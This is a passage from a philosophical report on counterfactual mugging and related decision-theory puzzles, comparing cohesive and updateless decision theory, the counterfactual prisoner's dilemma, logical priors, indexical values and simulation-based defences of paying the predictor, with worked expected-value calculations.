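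(The table uses the evidential version.)

### Coordinating with other people

The case is harder when both people must act. Suppose that after tails the predictor asks Ann and Bea separately for $50 each. After heads, it would have put $10,000 into their account only if both would have paid. Ann treats Bea's choice as independent of her own and thinks Bea would pay with probability *r*. If Ann pays, the couple's expected total changes by $5,000*r* − $25, so she should pay if *r* is above 0.005. But if she is sure that Bea would refuse, then under cohesive decision theory she should refuse too. Bea may reason the same way about Ann, and the couple will then lose a deal with an expected value of $4,950 before the toss.

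Meacham sketches a "global" version of his theory that allows for coordination between people. A global comprehensive strategy, *GCS*, assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. Its value is

GCoEU(*GCS*) = Σᵢ *cr*(*oup*ᵢ) × [Σⱼ *oup*ᵢ(*w*ⱼ : *GCS*) × *u*(*w*ⱼ)],

where each *oup*ᵢ is a hypothesis about the objective ur-prior. Meacham makes the prior objective so that he doesn't have to choose whose prior to use. Each agent does its own part of the best global strategy. For Ann and Bea, a strategy on which both pay is worth $4,950, one on which only one of them pays is worth −$25, and one on which neither pays is worth nothing. So Ann pays her $50.

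Ann pays even if she is certain that Bea will refuse. This is a serious drawback of the global version, because her $50 would then have earned nothing after heads either. The global version appeals to a time-slice theorist such as Hedden because it treats other people's choices like one's own. The personal version of cohesive decision theory coordinates an agent's choices only with that agent's other choices, while the global version coordinates them with everyone's. Each agent still ranks the strategies by its own utilities, so the global version would not require Ann to pay $100 for Bea's sake if she cared only about her own money.

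### The charge of begging the question

A defence of paying that appeals to an ur-prior needs no earlier self and gives one's past beliefs no special authority. Hedden's rule for belief already relies on an ur-prior *P*, so a time-slice theorist who accepts that rule has the probabilities needed for paying. The theorist still has to decide whether to choose by *P* itself or by *P* conditional on the total evidence.

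Several people put a complaint of this kind to Meacham, asking why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences when it could do what seems reasonable by its current ones. Meacham replies that this is hard to turn into a compelling argument. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way, the complaint assumes the standard theory is right, which is the point in dispute. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent that follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable by its current credences.

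One can state the complaint without the word "reasonable". An agent that pays after tails is certain that it is giving up $100 and that paying will bring about nothing it wants. Payers and refusers both accept this, but they disagree about whether it settles what the agent should do. Meacham's reply gives refusers no reason to think it doesn't.

DiGiovanni makes the opposite charge against people who defend policies. In transparent Newcomb, a defender might say that the agent is really choosing the policy of taking one box, and that this policy makes the most money even from the perspective of an agent that can see into both boxes. DiGiovanni replies that it makes the most money only relative to a prior that is uncertain about what the boxes contain. The agent has no such uncertainty, so the defender has assumed updatelessness. The same point applies to the mugging, where paying is the better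 policy only relative to a prior that is uncertain about how the coin landed.

Both charges are fair. Each side uses the probabilities it favours to measure the value of paying, then cites the result as a reason to favour those probabilities. To make progress, one side needs a consideration that the other already accepts.

### What might break the tie

Meacham thinks we should judge his theory by whether it gives intuitively correct verdicts across many cases. Some cases favour it. In one from Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it. EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox every time, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. You can expect to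 lose $7 over the series if you follow this advice. Under the evidential version of cohesive decision theory, you bet on the Yankees whatever the predictor tells you, and can expect to gain $7.

CDT also bets on the Yankees, but it does badly in another case Meacham discusses. The man Death is hunting is in the desert, an hour's walk from either city. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside then. As he walks towards one city, he comes to expect Death there, so he turns back. He wastes four hours this way before the jackals force him to choose. If he had followed the strategy that was best by his initial credences, he would have picked a city and walked straight to it.

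In the baseball case, the desert and Satan's Apple, following the cohesive rule makes the agent better off in the actual world, or can be expected to over a series of bets. A refuser can accept all three verdicts and look for a narrower rule that gives the same verdicts but doesn't require paying the predictor. The two sides disagree about the verdict in the mugging, so neither can use it as evidence.

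Meacham also admits that his theory has counterintuitive results. In one case, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and stay sober, so on his theory she should go, although she doesn't expect to stay sober. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sober evening at the bar is worth 10 to her, staying at home 0 and a drunken evening −100, and that she thinks she is 80% likely to drink if she goes. The expected value of going is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −78.

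The philosopher Brian Skyrms offered a more formal way to compare decision rules, which is to ask when a rule recommends itself. In Meacham's version, a rule is self-recommending from a given perspective if the strategies its followers act on are among those the rule ranks highest. Meacham doesn't expect any rule to pass from every perspective. For instance, an agent that knows it will forget something important may prefer a strategy that makes up for the loss. But he thinks a good rule should pass when an agent expects to update normally, keep its values and follow the rule. EDT fails in transparent Newcomb and CDT fails in Satan's Apple, while cohesive decision theory passes in both.

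In the mugging, CDT and EDT do not recommend themselves before the toss, when they rank a payer's strategy above their own, but they do after tails. Cohesive decision theory recommends itself at both times. Its only advantage here is therefore from the perspective before the toss, and a refuser who knows the result can ask why that perspective should still count.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when agents maintain their properties over time, which it calls tiling, and sketches results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Demski has said elsewhere that such results always depend on assumptions. One critic argued that an updateless agent might not want to leave a later decision to its later self, because the two selves' choices may be correlated with different things. Even if an updateless agent would keep its decision rule when it could change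 it, and an updateful agent would not, this would show only that the updateless rule is stable, not that it is correct. An agent with a fixed desire never to pay predictors might also keep its rule forever.

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay about how to update on one's own existence, argues that losses judged from an advance perspective are irrelevant if you never actually held that perspective. This principle would favour refusing, because nobody ever chose from an ur-prior, so it would have no authority over choice. But Hedden's rule for belief also gives ur-priors authority, so the fact that nobody ever held them can't be a general objection to them. A refuser has to add that ur-priors may guide us only in combination with all our evidence, which a payer denies.

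A practical way out is to hedge. Chris Leong, who pressed Demski on the agent that made no commitment, considered the argument that you should pay even if there is only a one in fifty chance that the case for refusing is wrong. If *r* is your credence that payers are right, paying is worth $4,950*r* − $100(1 − *r*), which is positive when *r* is above about 0.02. This is close to the threshold for *q*, for the same reason. Leong set the argument aside because it may help you decide what to do if you meet the predictor, but it doesn't explain what makes paying right. It also adds together values that rival theories calculate using different probabilities. A refuser may reply that even if they are wrong about the theory, they won't receive any of the $4,950.

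These considerations should not move someone who is confident that a choice must take account of everything the agent knows. That person can consistently refuse to pay. But they can no longer say that anyone who pays must be obeying a former self, because a payer can believe that the right way to choose now is by probabilities that leave out some of the evidence.

### How much the prior should leave out

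Payers then have to say which evidence to leave out. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defines an updateless EDT agent as one that acts on the best policy "with respect to some prior", but this definition leaves open which prior to use. The choice seems obvious for a coin, but much less so when the predictor uses a digit of pi.

If the digit is odd, ur-priors that satisfy the standard axioms of probability assign probability 1 to its being odd. Even if the agent didn't know this before the predictor spoke, it does afterwards, so its *q* falls to zero and paying is worth −$100. With these ur-priors, the agent pays if the predictor tosses a coin and refuses if the predictor uses a digit of pi, even if the agent was equally uncertain about both outcomes.

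On the literal reading, the agent should pay in a mugging that depends on a distant digit if its first credences gave odd and even the same probability. But nobody is born knowing arithmetic, so if an infant's ignorance counts, an adult should also pay in a mugging that depends on whether two and two make four. An agent may also be unsure whether the right ur-priors include all of mathematics. If it has a credence of 0.05 that they leave the digit open, paying has an expected value of $152.50.

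*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* reaches a similar result without appealing to anyone's first credences. Suppose an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit has to decide whether a program acting for it will pay. In this report's terms, it is choosing whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. An AI that bets on digits as it bets on coins should accept. Consistency then seems to require it to keep the same prior over mathematical facts forever, and to pay even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which reports discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also holds that an agent too limited to compute the digit should agree to pay.

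Demski concedes that how much information the prior should include is partly subjective, even for updateless decision theory. He thinks it sensible to refuse a mugging on the first digit of pi, but for the fifth he would not call paying or refusing right or wrong. This attitude is reasonable for someone who thinks the prior is whatever the agent knew when it became updateless. It is less helpful to someone who wants a rule that doesn't mention the agent's history, because they need a principle for deciding which mathematical facts to leave out of the prior.

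It is also harder to say what the predictor is supposed to predict. Suppose the digit is even, and the predictor has to work out what you would do if it were odd. In a discussion with Nesov, someone proposed that you check the digit yourself, refuse if it is odd, and pay if it is even. If the digit is odd, you keep your $100. If it is even, the predictor simulates you being told that it is odd. The simulated you checks, finds that it is even and pays, so you receive $10,000. So you seem to do best by using what you have calculated.

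Nesov's predictor instead alters the agent's program so that the calculation comes out odd, then looks at what the altered program does. An agent that refuses whenever its calculation gives an odd digit therefore gets nothing. A reader asked whether Nesov would also pay if the predictor used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how anyone could work out what would happen if 0 were odd. A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the problem has no definite answer if you verify the digit, because checking an even digit would have shown you that it was even. The problem is well defined if you don't check, since the predictor can then work out how you would respond to a false announcement.

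The mugging with pi is therefore a fair test only for an agent that trusts what the predictor says about the digit. Even then, the heads branch is harder to make sense of than it is with a coin. A comment under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* points out that leaving out empirical facts fits well with the view that all possible worlds are real, but that it is unclear what view of reality would fit leaving out mathematical facts.

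### How long to keep the prior

Even an ordinary coin raises the question of whether an agent should ignore the result forever. Demski imagines that the predictor returns every week with the same offer, based on a single coin flip that landed tails. Had it landed heads, the predictor would have brought $10,000 every week. Judged by a prior of one half, each request is as good a deal as the first. An agent that pays for fifty years will hand over $260,000 and receive nothing. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish.

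Demski considers a requirement he calls eventual learning, though he doesn't fully endorse it. The agent always chooses using a prior that reflects some of its observations, and the prior reflects more of them over time. The agent may pay at first, but it eventually accepts that the coin landed tails and stops. Some readers did not share his reaction to the example. One had no objection to paying every week, and another thought the case no different from a single mugging in which the predictor asks for a recurring payment. Demski agreed that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition.

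Demski worries more generally that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior includes many strange possibilities. An updateless agent might refuse to pay the predictor on Earth because lizards in some other possible world would have rewarded it for refusing. The Nomega case presents the same difficulty, and Demski thinks it is worse for an updateless agent because evidence that it lives on Earth doesn't remove the lizards from its calculation. A reader answered that ordinary Bayesians can also have absurd priors, for example about a god who rewards people for never eating apples, and that reasonable priors would give such beings little weight. The reader doubted that priors are merely subjective and thought philosophy should work out what they ought to be.

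### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also omit a possibility because the agent never thought of it. Nesov's agent, for example, had no probabilities for such a deal before the predictor spoke. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of something new. They are concerned that AI systems may commit to a policy before they have thought of everything relevant.

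A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent revises its prior to what it should have been at the start, judged by what the agent is now aware of, and then follows the policy that is best by the revised prior. Revising the prior in this way is different from updating on evidence. When the agent hears of the deal, it becomes aware of a new possibility and has to assign that possibility a prior probability. When it hears that the coin landed tails, it receives evidence about a possibility it has already thought of, and it ignores that evidence when it ranks policies.

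Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. A predictor moves first, and Alice sees its move before choosing her own. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will keep going whatever it does. A crazy predictor never swerves. If *p* is the prior probability that the predictor is crazy, Alice's expected payoff from always keeping going is −10*p*, because she crashes only against the crazy predictor. Her expected payoff from swerving whenever the predictor doesn't is −1, so she should adopt that policy if *p* is greater than 1/10.

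Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors and plans to keep going. She then sees the predictor keep going, and it occurs to her that it may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she keeps going anyway and may crash. If she is open-minded, she asks what *p* should have been from the start, and swerves if the answer is above 1/10. A normal predictor can exploit this by keeping going just to give her that idea. She then gets −1 when she could have had 0.

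An agent can avoid this by being open-minded only when that doesn't make it exploitable. But in this game, Alice would then have to keep going even when she thinks a crazy predictor is likely enough to make swerving the better policy. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior, and they prefer the optimal rule.

In counterfactual mugging, which they don't discuss, an open-minded agent becomes aware of the deal and the coin when the predictor speaks. If it decides that its prior should have given the coin even odds, it pays. If someone then tells it about Nomega, it has to revise its prior again. It should refuse if it concludes that Nomega had more than about a one in three chance of being the one to appear. So someone who wants the agent to refuse may only need to tell it about Nomega.

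The proposal does not specify what the revised prior should be. Macé and colleagues mention giving equal weight to each hypothesis or more weight to simple ones. They also discuss reverse Bayesianism, which adds a new possibility without changing the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Critics object that becoming aware of something can itself be a reason to change those ratios. The agent's principles for choosing priors may also change as it reflects, and Macé and colleagues suggest that it should be able to revisit its commitments when that happens.

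The proposal also needs a starting point, and Macé and colleagues use the perspective from which the agent decides to become updateless. If Nesov's agent decides this only after learning that the coin landed tails, that perspective already includes the result, so the agent should refuse to pay. One of the three has connected their proposal with Meacham's theory by taking an agent's ur-prior to be the prior it should have had if it had been more aware. An ur-prior isn't tied to a particular time, so an agent that used one would pay however late it became updateless.

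## Judging defences that appeal to correlated choices and unrealised outcomes

An agent that knows the coin landed tails, and uses that knowledge in its choice, still has a reason to pay if it cares about what would have happened after heads and thinks its present choice makes a difference to that outcome. Both conditions are necessary, but defenders of paying often give only one. Some say that the agent's choice determines what the predictor finds in the heads branch, and others say that the agent should care about itself in that branch.

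### What paying is worth after tails

A simple formula, which is not drawn from the literature, keeps the two apart. After tails, paying is worth

−$100 + *w* × *r* × $10,000.

The weight *w* is how much a dollar in the heads branch matters to the agent, relative to a dollar in the tails branch. The term *r* is how much paying raises the probability of the reward in the heads branch, by whatever kind of dependence the agent's decision theory counts. Paying wins only if *w* × *r* is above 0.01. (The earlier threshold of 1/101 was for weights that add up to 1. As a ratio of one branch to the other, it is the same 1/100.)

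| Agent | *w* | *r* | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares equally about both branches, follows orthodox CDT | 1 | 0 | −$100 |
| Cares only about the tails branch, follows EDT | 0 | 1 | −$100 |
| Cares equally about both branches, follows EDT | 1 | 1 | $9,900 |
| Cares slightly about the heads branch, thinks the link is good but imperfect | 0.02 | 0.9 | $80 |

An orthodox CDT agent has an *r* of zero because paying after tails has no effect on what happens after heads, so it refuses however much it cares about the heads branch. For an FDT agent, which treats its act and the prediction as outputs of the same function, *r* is close to 1. But if that agent updates on the coin's result and cares only about the branch it is in, its *w* is zero and it also refuses.

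An updateless agent also gives the heads branch weight, but that weight comes from its prior, so *w* is 1 for a fair coin. The agents in the table are certain of tails, and their *w* depends only on what they want.

CDT and FDT differ in more than their preferences. Some readers of the literature have suggested that preferences are the main difference, with FDT valuing all copies of an agent equally and CDT valuing only the copy that is choosing. But in the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, an FDT agent cooperates even if it cares nothing for the copy, because its own payoff depends on what the copy does. The suggestion fits the mugging much better, because the agent that pays there gets nothing.

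Demski makes a similar distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In what he calls all-upside cases, such as a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can simulate the predictor, an agent that chooses updatelessly does better in the situation it is actually in. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case. The gains go to other possible selves, which the agent no longer believes in, and its prior determines whether those gains outweigh the cost. A commenter objected that the gains go to different possible selves in both kinds of case, and that the real difference is whether the choosing self would exist regardless of its choice. Demski largely agreed, and said that in an all-upside case your choice rules out some possible worlds in a way that is definitely an improvement, while in the mugging you are taking a gamble.

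He also thinks that one can build theories that handle all-upside cases without paying in the mugging, but that no natural theory is likely to pay in the mugging without handling all-upside cases. The formula suggests that this is because a theory can recognise that a choice is linked to a prediction without giving any weight to branches the agent has ruled out. Weight on those branches, however, affects a choice only if the theory also recognises a link.

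### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

Chris Leong and the LessWrong user cousin_it independently thought of a case where the link is enough. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, the predictor asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on the other result.

| Policy | Total after tails | Total after heads |
|---|---|---|
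| Pay on both results | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after tails | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after heads | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both results | $0 | $0 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is you, after the other result.

Suppose the coin landed tails. Let *s* be the probability that you would have paid after heads if you pay now, minus the probability that you would have paid after heads if you refuse now. Paying is then worth

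−$100 + *s* × $10,000

in the tails branch alone, so you should pay if *s* is above 0.01. The weight *w* has dropped out because you receive the reward in the branch you are in. Someone who cares about nothing outside that branch can still pay.

People who refuse to pay in the mugging often say that they should consider only the branches consistent with what they know. Leong thought that anyone who followed this principle would also refuse in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, and so end up with $0 when they could have had $9,900. He accepted that someone who pays in the dilemma needn't pay in the mugging, but he thought the dilemma defeated the best objection to doing so.

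A commenter on *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty*, a later post by Leong, said that an EDT agent also gets the $9,900 if it believes that its choices after heads and after tails are sufficiently correlated. Someone who pays in this case but refuses in the mugging can explain that the paying strategy is better here even in their own branch, so this case gives them no reason to consider outcomes in any other branch.

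### What the agent knows about its own consistency

Another critic made the same point in more detail, and Leong tried to answer by stating more exactly the principle that any fact you know before you decide must hold in every alternative you consider. After tails, you therefore compare paying after tails with refusing after tails. But the principle leaves open what to assume about the choice you would have made after heads. Leong treated that choice as independent of the present one, which makes *s* zero, while the critic treated the two as linked because the same reasoning produces both. He compared heads and tails to the room colours in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of you, one in a green room and the other in a blue room. The colours distinguish the copies but don't affect what either decides.

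Leong treated the choices as independent because he thought an agent should set aside what it knows about how it decides. Otherwise, an agent that knew it always maximised utility could rule out every option except the best one and would have nothing left to compare. He later accepted that this goes too far. An agent might well know that it will act the same way on both results without yet knowing which act it will choose. For such an agent *s* is 1, and it can expect paying to bring it the $10,000.

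He then proposed fixing this by making the case asymmetric, so that the predictor asks for $200 after tails and $100 after heads. An agent that knows it decides consistently can no longer infer that it would pay $200 from the fact that it would pay $100.

The change is too small to affect most agents' decisions. Paying the $200 is worthwhile if *s* is above 0.02, and most agents that would pay $100 for a reward of $10,000 would reason the same way about $200. A larger gap makes the problem harder. Suppose the predictor asks for $9,000 after tails and still asks for $100 after heads. An agent that cares only about its own branch and puts *s* at 0.5 values paying after tails at −$9,000 + $5,000 = −$4,000, so it refuses. If the coin had landed heads, it could have worked out that it would refuse the larger request whatever it did about the smaller one, so it would have refused then too. It ends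 up with $0 on either result. An agent that cares equally about both branches doesn't need the link between its two choices. It pays $9,000 after tails and $100 after heads because each payment secures $10,000 in the other branch. It ends up with $1,000 after tails or $9,900 after heads.

Concern for the other branch can therefore make an agent richer whichever way the coin lands. When cousin_it first described the case, he said he couldn't think of a reverse case, where an agent without that concern gets more for certain. There can't be one if the predictor's rewards depend only on what agents would do. An agent that gives both branches equal weight chooses the policy with the highest total across the two. If another policy paid more on both results, its total would be higher, so the agent would have chosen it.

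This is a good reason to want to be an agent that cares, if you don't yet know which problems you will face. But after the coin lands tails in the original mugging, the agent that doesn't care still has more money.

### Raising the stakes, and changing the coin

In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong revised the case so that refusing looks worse. The predictor tosses the coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It explains all this, tells you how the coin landed, and asks for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope. If the prediction is that you would have refused, the predictor does $1 million worth of damage to you.

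Leong challenges the assumption that when you observe something, you stop caring about the possible worlds where you would have observed something else. He took this assumption from Scott Garrabrant, the co-author of *Embedded Agency*, who thinks that every argument for maximising expected utility depends on it. Leong compares refusing to pay with pressing a button that saves you a trivial amount in your own branch and destroys a great deal of value in the other. If you don't care about the other branch, you press it. But you would also have pressed it in the other branch, so you suffer the damage either way.

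One reader said he would refuse because his other self doesn't exist, so nobody would ever be punished. Someone else pointed out that this misreads the case. The envelope is real and contains a prediction of how this reader would have reasoned on the other result. He had just explained that reasoning, so he should expect to lose the $1 million. Another reader thought it mattered that the predictor was now using a threat instead of a reward, since people who give in to threats attract more of them. Leong answered that one should assume that nobody will find out and that refusing won't deter anyone.

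With the new amounts, paying requires a correlation of only one in a million. The case is therefore a severe test of agents that see no link at all between their choices, such as orthodox CDT agents, but CDT agents already lose money for the same reason in Newcomb's problem. It is a poorer test of whether one should care about other branches, because almost anyone who sees a link will now pay even without caring about them. Leong's asymmetric version tests this better, provided the gap between the two requests is large.

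His version with a digit of pi is more informative. The predictor uses the parity of the 10,000th digit, which you can't calculate, and asks for $100 whether the digit is odd or even. If the digit is odd, it couldn't have been even, so there may seem to be no other result on which you could have paid. Leong argues that this case differs less from a coin toss than it seems to, because in a deterministic universe the coin could only have landed as it did. You don't notice that heads was impossible because you lack information about the world, and you don't notice that an even digit was impossible because you lack computing power. He does grant that one can describe two consistent worlds that fit what you know about the coin, but not two that fit what you know about the digit.

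The predictor doesn't need such a world, because it only has to work out how you would respond to being told that the digit was even. Your response to that message is a fact about you, so it can be correlated with your response to the message you received. People who pay still get $9,900 in the real world. Leong's conclusion that one should also pay in the ordinary mugging with a digit of pi doesn't follow, because there the reward would have come only if the digit had been even, so an agent that pays has to give weight to an impossible outcome.

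### Caring about a branch that did not happen

The mugging requires a *w* above zero, and an agent might simply have one. Stastny discusses this possibility in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*. An agent may notice that it would receive a large payoff in another world if and only if it pays in this one, and it may care intrinsically about that other world. If it also follows EDT or timeless decision theory, it will pay without having changed its decision theory or committed itself to anything.

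You might have such preferences because you believe that the other world exists. If *c* is your credence that somewhere there is a world in which the coin landed heads, and you care as much about yourself there as here, then *w* equals *c*, and with a perfect predictor you should pay if *c* is above 0.01. Stastny remarks that this may not count as caring about a counterfactual world, because the agent thinks the world is real. Nesov's stipulation about other branches in *Counterfactual Mugging* also rules out this reason, so in his case the preference gives you a reason to pay only if it is about something that you believe happened nowhere.

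Leong asked why anyone should care about what isn't real. He suspected that unrealised possibilities belong to our descriptions of the world and not to the world itself. Even if they are real in some sense, he thought, we can imagine an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves as easily as one that likes being hit on the head with a hammer. The defence would then give a reason to pay only to agents that do care about their counterfactual selves.

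Two attitudes could reduce *w* to zero. You may regard the person in the heads branch as somebody else, because that person has had an experience you haven't had. Or you may regard that person as you but think that what happens to you in a branch that never came about doesn't matter. Someone could hold either attitude without the other. For example, a man might give up $100 so that a living copy of himself that left the room a minute ago gets $10,000, and still refuse to pay the predictor, only because the beneficiary in that case doesn't exist.

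Preferences also come in degrees, which distinguishes agents that pay out of concern from updateless agents. Suppose the predictor would have given only $101 after heads. An updateless agent with a fair coin still pays $100, because before the toss the policy of paying was worth 50 cents. An agent that pays out of concern should do so only if *w* is above 100/101, or about 0.99. With a *w* of 0.5, it pays in Nesov's case, where paying is worth $4,900 to it, and refuses when the reward is $101. Neither choice is a mistake by its own standard. A defender of paying who thinks this agent should also pay when the reward is $101 must be relying on something other than its preferences, such as a prior.

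Concern for unrealised outcomes is an even weaker reason to pay when the predictor uses a digit of pi. Stastny thinks it is nonsensical to have intrinsic preferences about impossible worlds. Once the predictor tells you that the digit is odd, you know that there is no possible world in which an even digit brings you the reward. He mentions that there may still be possible worlds for you to care about, in which the predictor bet on the opposite parity and an odd digit earns the reward, and that your choice here may be linked to what happens in them. But he notes that in many such problems a deterministic process picks the mathematical fact, and there may be no world in which it picked the opposite bet.

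### Indexical values

People seem to care about themselves in a way that depends on where they find themselves. Philosophers call such values indexical, after words like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who uses them and where. Your wish to be out of pain is indexical, but a wish that the owner of a certain passport be out of pain is not, even if the passport is yours.

Wei Dai says that updateless decision theory assumes such values away, and that he hadn't fully intended this. The theory's utility function assigns a value to a whole course of events, without information about which person in those events is the agent. An updateless agent can still value one copy of itself more than another, but those values have to stay fixed whatever it observes. Dai thinks this helps explain why many people find the theory's verdicts so strange.

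The conflict appears even when everyone is real. In a comment on his post *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai imagines that you are about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, you have no reason to favour either copy, so you would want the chooser to give the other copy two units. Afterwards, if the chooser is as selfish as you are, it will take the one unit for itself. So before the copying, you would want to change what you will care about afterwards.

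Dai describes three ways to design a selfish agent. The first agent values only what it perceives, as does AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent. The second has fixed values that refer to a detailed description of itself, which its builder included. The third starts out caring about everyone, but after each observation, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

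Dai says that the first and third designs refuse to pay the predictor. Before the toss, the third design cares about its possible selves on both results, so its *w* in the formula is 1. When it hears that the coin landed tails, it stops caring about the self that would have heard "heads", and *w* drops to zero. No change in its views about correlation would then make it pay.

These two designs are also unstable. An agent of the third kind that could rewrite itself would freeze its current values so that later observations couldn't narrow them further, which would make it an agent of the second kind. Dai thinks a person might instead conclude that letting observations change her values was a mistake, and decide to rewind them. If she rewinds them to before her first observation, she is no longer selfish. Dai doesn't say which we should do, and he allows that we might reasonably keep our unstable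 values.

In the mugging, an agent that freezes its values after hearing that the coin landed tails keeps *w* at zero and refuses to pay, while one that rewinds them to before the toss returns *w* to 1 and pays. The instability alone therefore gives a refuser a reason to protect its present values from future observations, but no reason to pay, because those values already exclude the heads branch.

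A selfish agent can also care about other branches. As a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, one can care about a single individual's welfare in every possible course of events. Such a person may be unmoved by strangers and still pay $100 for the sake of what she would have received if the coin had landed heads.

### Whether either ingredient needs a norm across time

The term *r* depends on what the agent now believes about the link between its choice and the prediction. Two agents with the same present beliefs have the same *r*, even if one has refused every such request for years and has forgotten doing so. The prediction came before the choice, but the agent isn't trying to match it or anything else in the past. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, *s* links the choices the agent would make on two incompatible results. The agent never makes both choices, so they can't be acts at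 different times that ought to be consistent.

An agent that already cares about the heads branch doesn't need a diachronic norm either. Its *w* is part of what it wants now, so two agents with the same present wants have the same *w*, whatever they wanted yesterday. A time-slice theorist can therefore accept that such an agent ought to pay, provided the theorist treats as relevant the kind of dependence that makes *r* large enough.

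A defence relies on a norm across time when it says that an agent who has lost its concern for the unrealised branch should have kept it. Two agents might both be indifferent to the heads branch now, though one cared about it until it heard the result and the other never did. Only the first violates a norm against letting observations change what you care about, although their present states are identical. Dai's option of rewinding one's values depends on such a norm, or on a present wish to have one's earlier values. A defender could treat the two agents alike by holding that everyone ought to care about unrealised branches. That norm would be synchronic, but it prescribes what agents should want for its own sake, which decision theories normally leave to the agent.

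The case of an agent born into the problem shows that paying does not require a shared past. If the predictor created the agent with concern for what would have happened after heads, and the agent counts the prediction as linked to its choice, it pays. Stastny says this defence applies to such agents if they have enough credence that a world exists where they were born into the other branch. With equal concern for both worlds and a perfect predictor, a credence of 0.05 makes paying worth $400. If the predictor created the agent without any such concern, the agent has no earlier values to return to, and it refuses.

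Ann and Bea share a bank account, and Bea would have received the reward. Ann's reason to pay depends on her concern for the branch in which the coin landed heads, and concern for Bea alone isn't enough. If Ann pays, the actual Bea gets nothing and their account loses $100. Ann can therefore love Bea as much as herself, have a *w* of zero, and refuse. If she cares about the account as it would have been after heads, paying is worth $9,900 to her, whichever of them would have received the reward.

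Whether Ann and Bea have talked matters more in a shared version of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the predictor asks Ann for $100 after tails and would have asked Bea after heads, and in each case puts $10,000 into the account if the other would have paid. Ann thinks Bea would have paid with probability 0.8 if Ann pays, and 0.3 if Ann refuses. Paying is then worth −$100 + (0.8 − 0.3) × $10,000 = $4,900 more than refusing, even if Ann gives no weight to the heads branch. If they had discussed such offers beforehand, Ann might be more confident that they think alike, and *s* would be higher. That past conversation would affect her choice only through what she now believes.

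The remaining agent gives the unrealised branch no weight. For this agent, paying is worth −$100 at every value of *r*, so telling it more about how its choice is linked to the prediction gives it no reason to pay. The other arguments one could offer it depend on what its indifference consists in.

The agent may still rank a heads world in which it receives $10,000 above one in which it doesn't, and ignore that ranking when deciding only because it knows the coin landed tails. A defender who appeals to a prior can then argue that the agent shouldn't use the coin's result in this way. The strategy of paying is worth $4,950 to the agent on the version of Meacham's theory that uses its present utilities.

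Alternatively, the agent may have stopped preferring the first of those heads worlds to the second. Setting aside the result no longer helps, because the reward is worth nothing to the agent even if heads is given a probability of one half. By its present utilities, the strategy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50. Meacham's other formula uses the agent's initial utilities, so it still gives $4,950 if the agent once wanted money on either result, but only by relying on wants that the agent no longer has. If the agent never cared about money in the heads branch, both formulas give −$50 and it should refuse.

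## Judging defences that appeal to doubt about being simulated

In the defences so far, the agent can treat the predictor's request as proof that the coin landed tails. But suppose the predictor learns people's answers by simulating them. When the coin lands heads, it finds out what you would have done after tails by running a detailed simulation of you, telling the simulation that the coin landed tails, and asking it for $100. The simulation hears exactly what you hear, so you may be the simulation. If you are, the coin landed heads, and your answer decides whether the real you receives $10,000.

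Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, makes this argument about Newcomb's problem. Neal thinks the only plausible way to predict a difficult choice very accurately is to measure the chooser's brain and simulate their thinking. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation is conscious too, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it.

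Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem for an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, so even a CDT agent should take one box.

### One simulation

In the simplest version of the mugging, the predictor runs one simulation, and only after heads. One person then hears the request on each result: the real you after tails, or the simulated you after heads. If you think the two equally likely, paying is worth

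0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

This is the same as the *ex ante* figure, but here one half is your credence given everything you have heard. The sum is valid under CDT because both terms describe effects of your act. If you are real, paying costs you $100, and if you are simulated, it causes the reward. The argument doesn't require an earlier self or a prior that leaves out some of your evidence. It doesn't require exactly even odds either, since paying is worthwhile whenever your credence in being the simulation is above 1/101.

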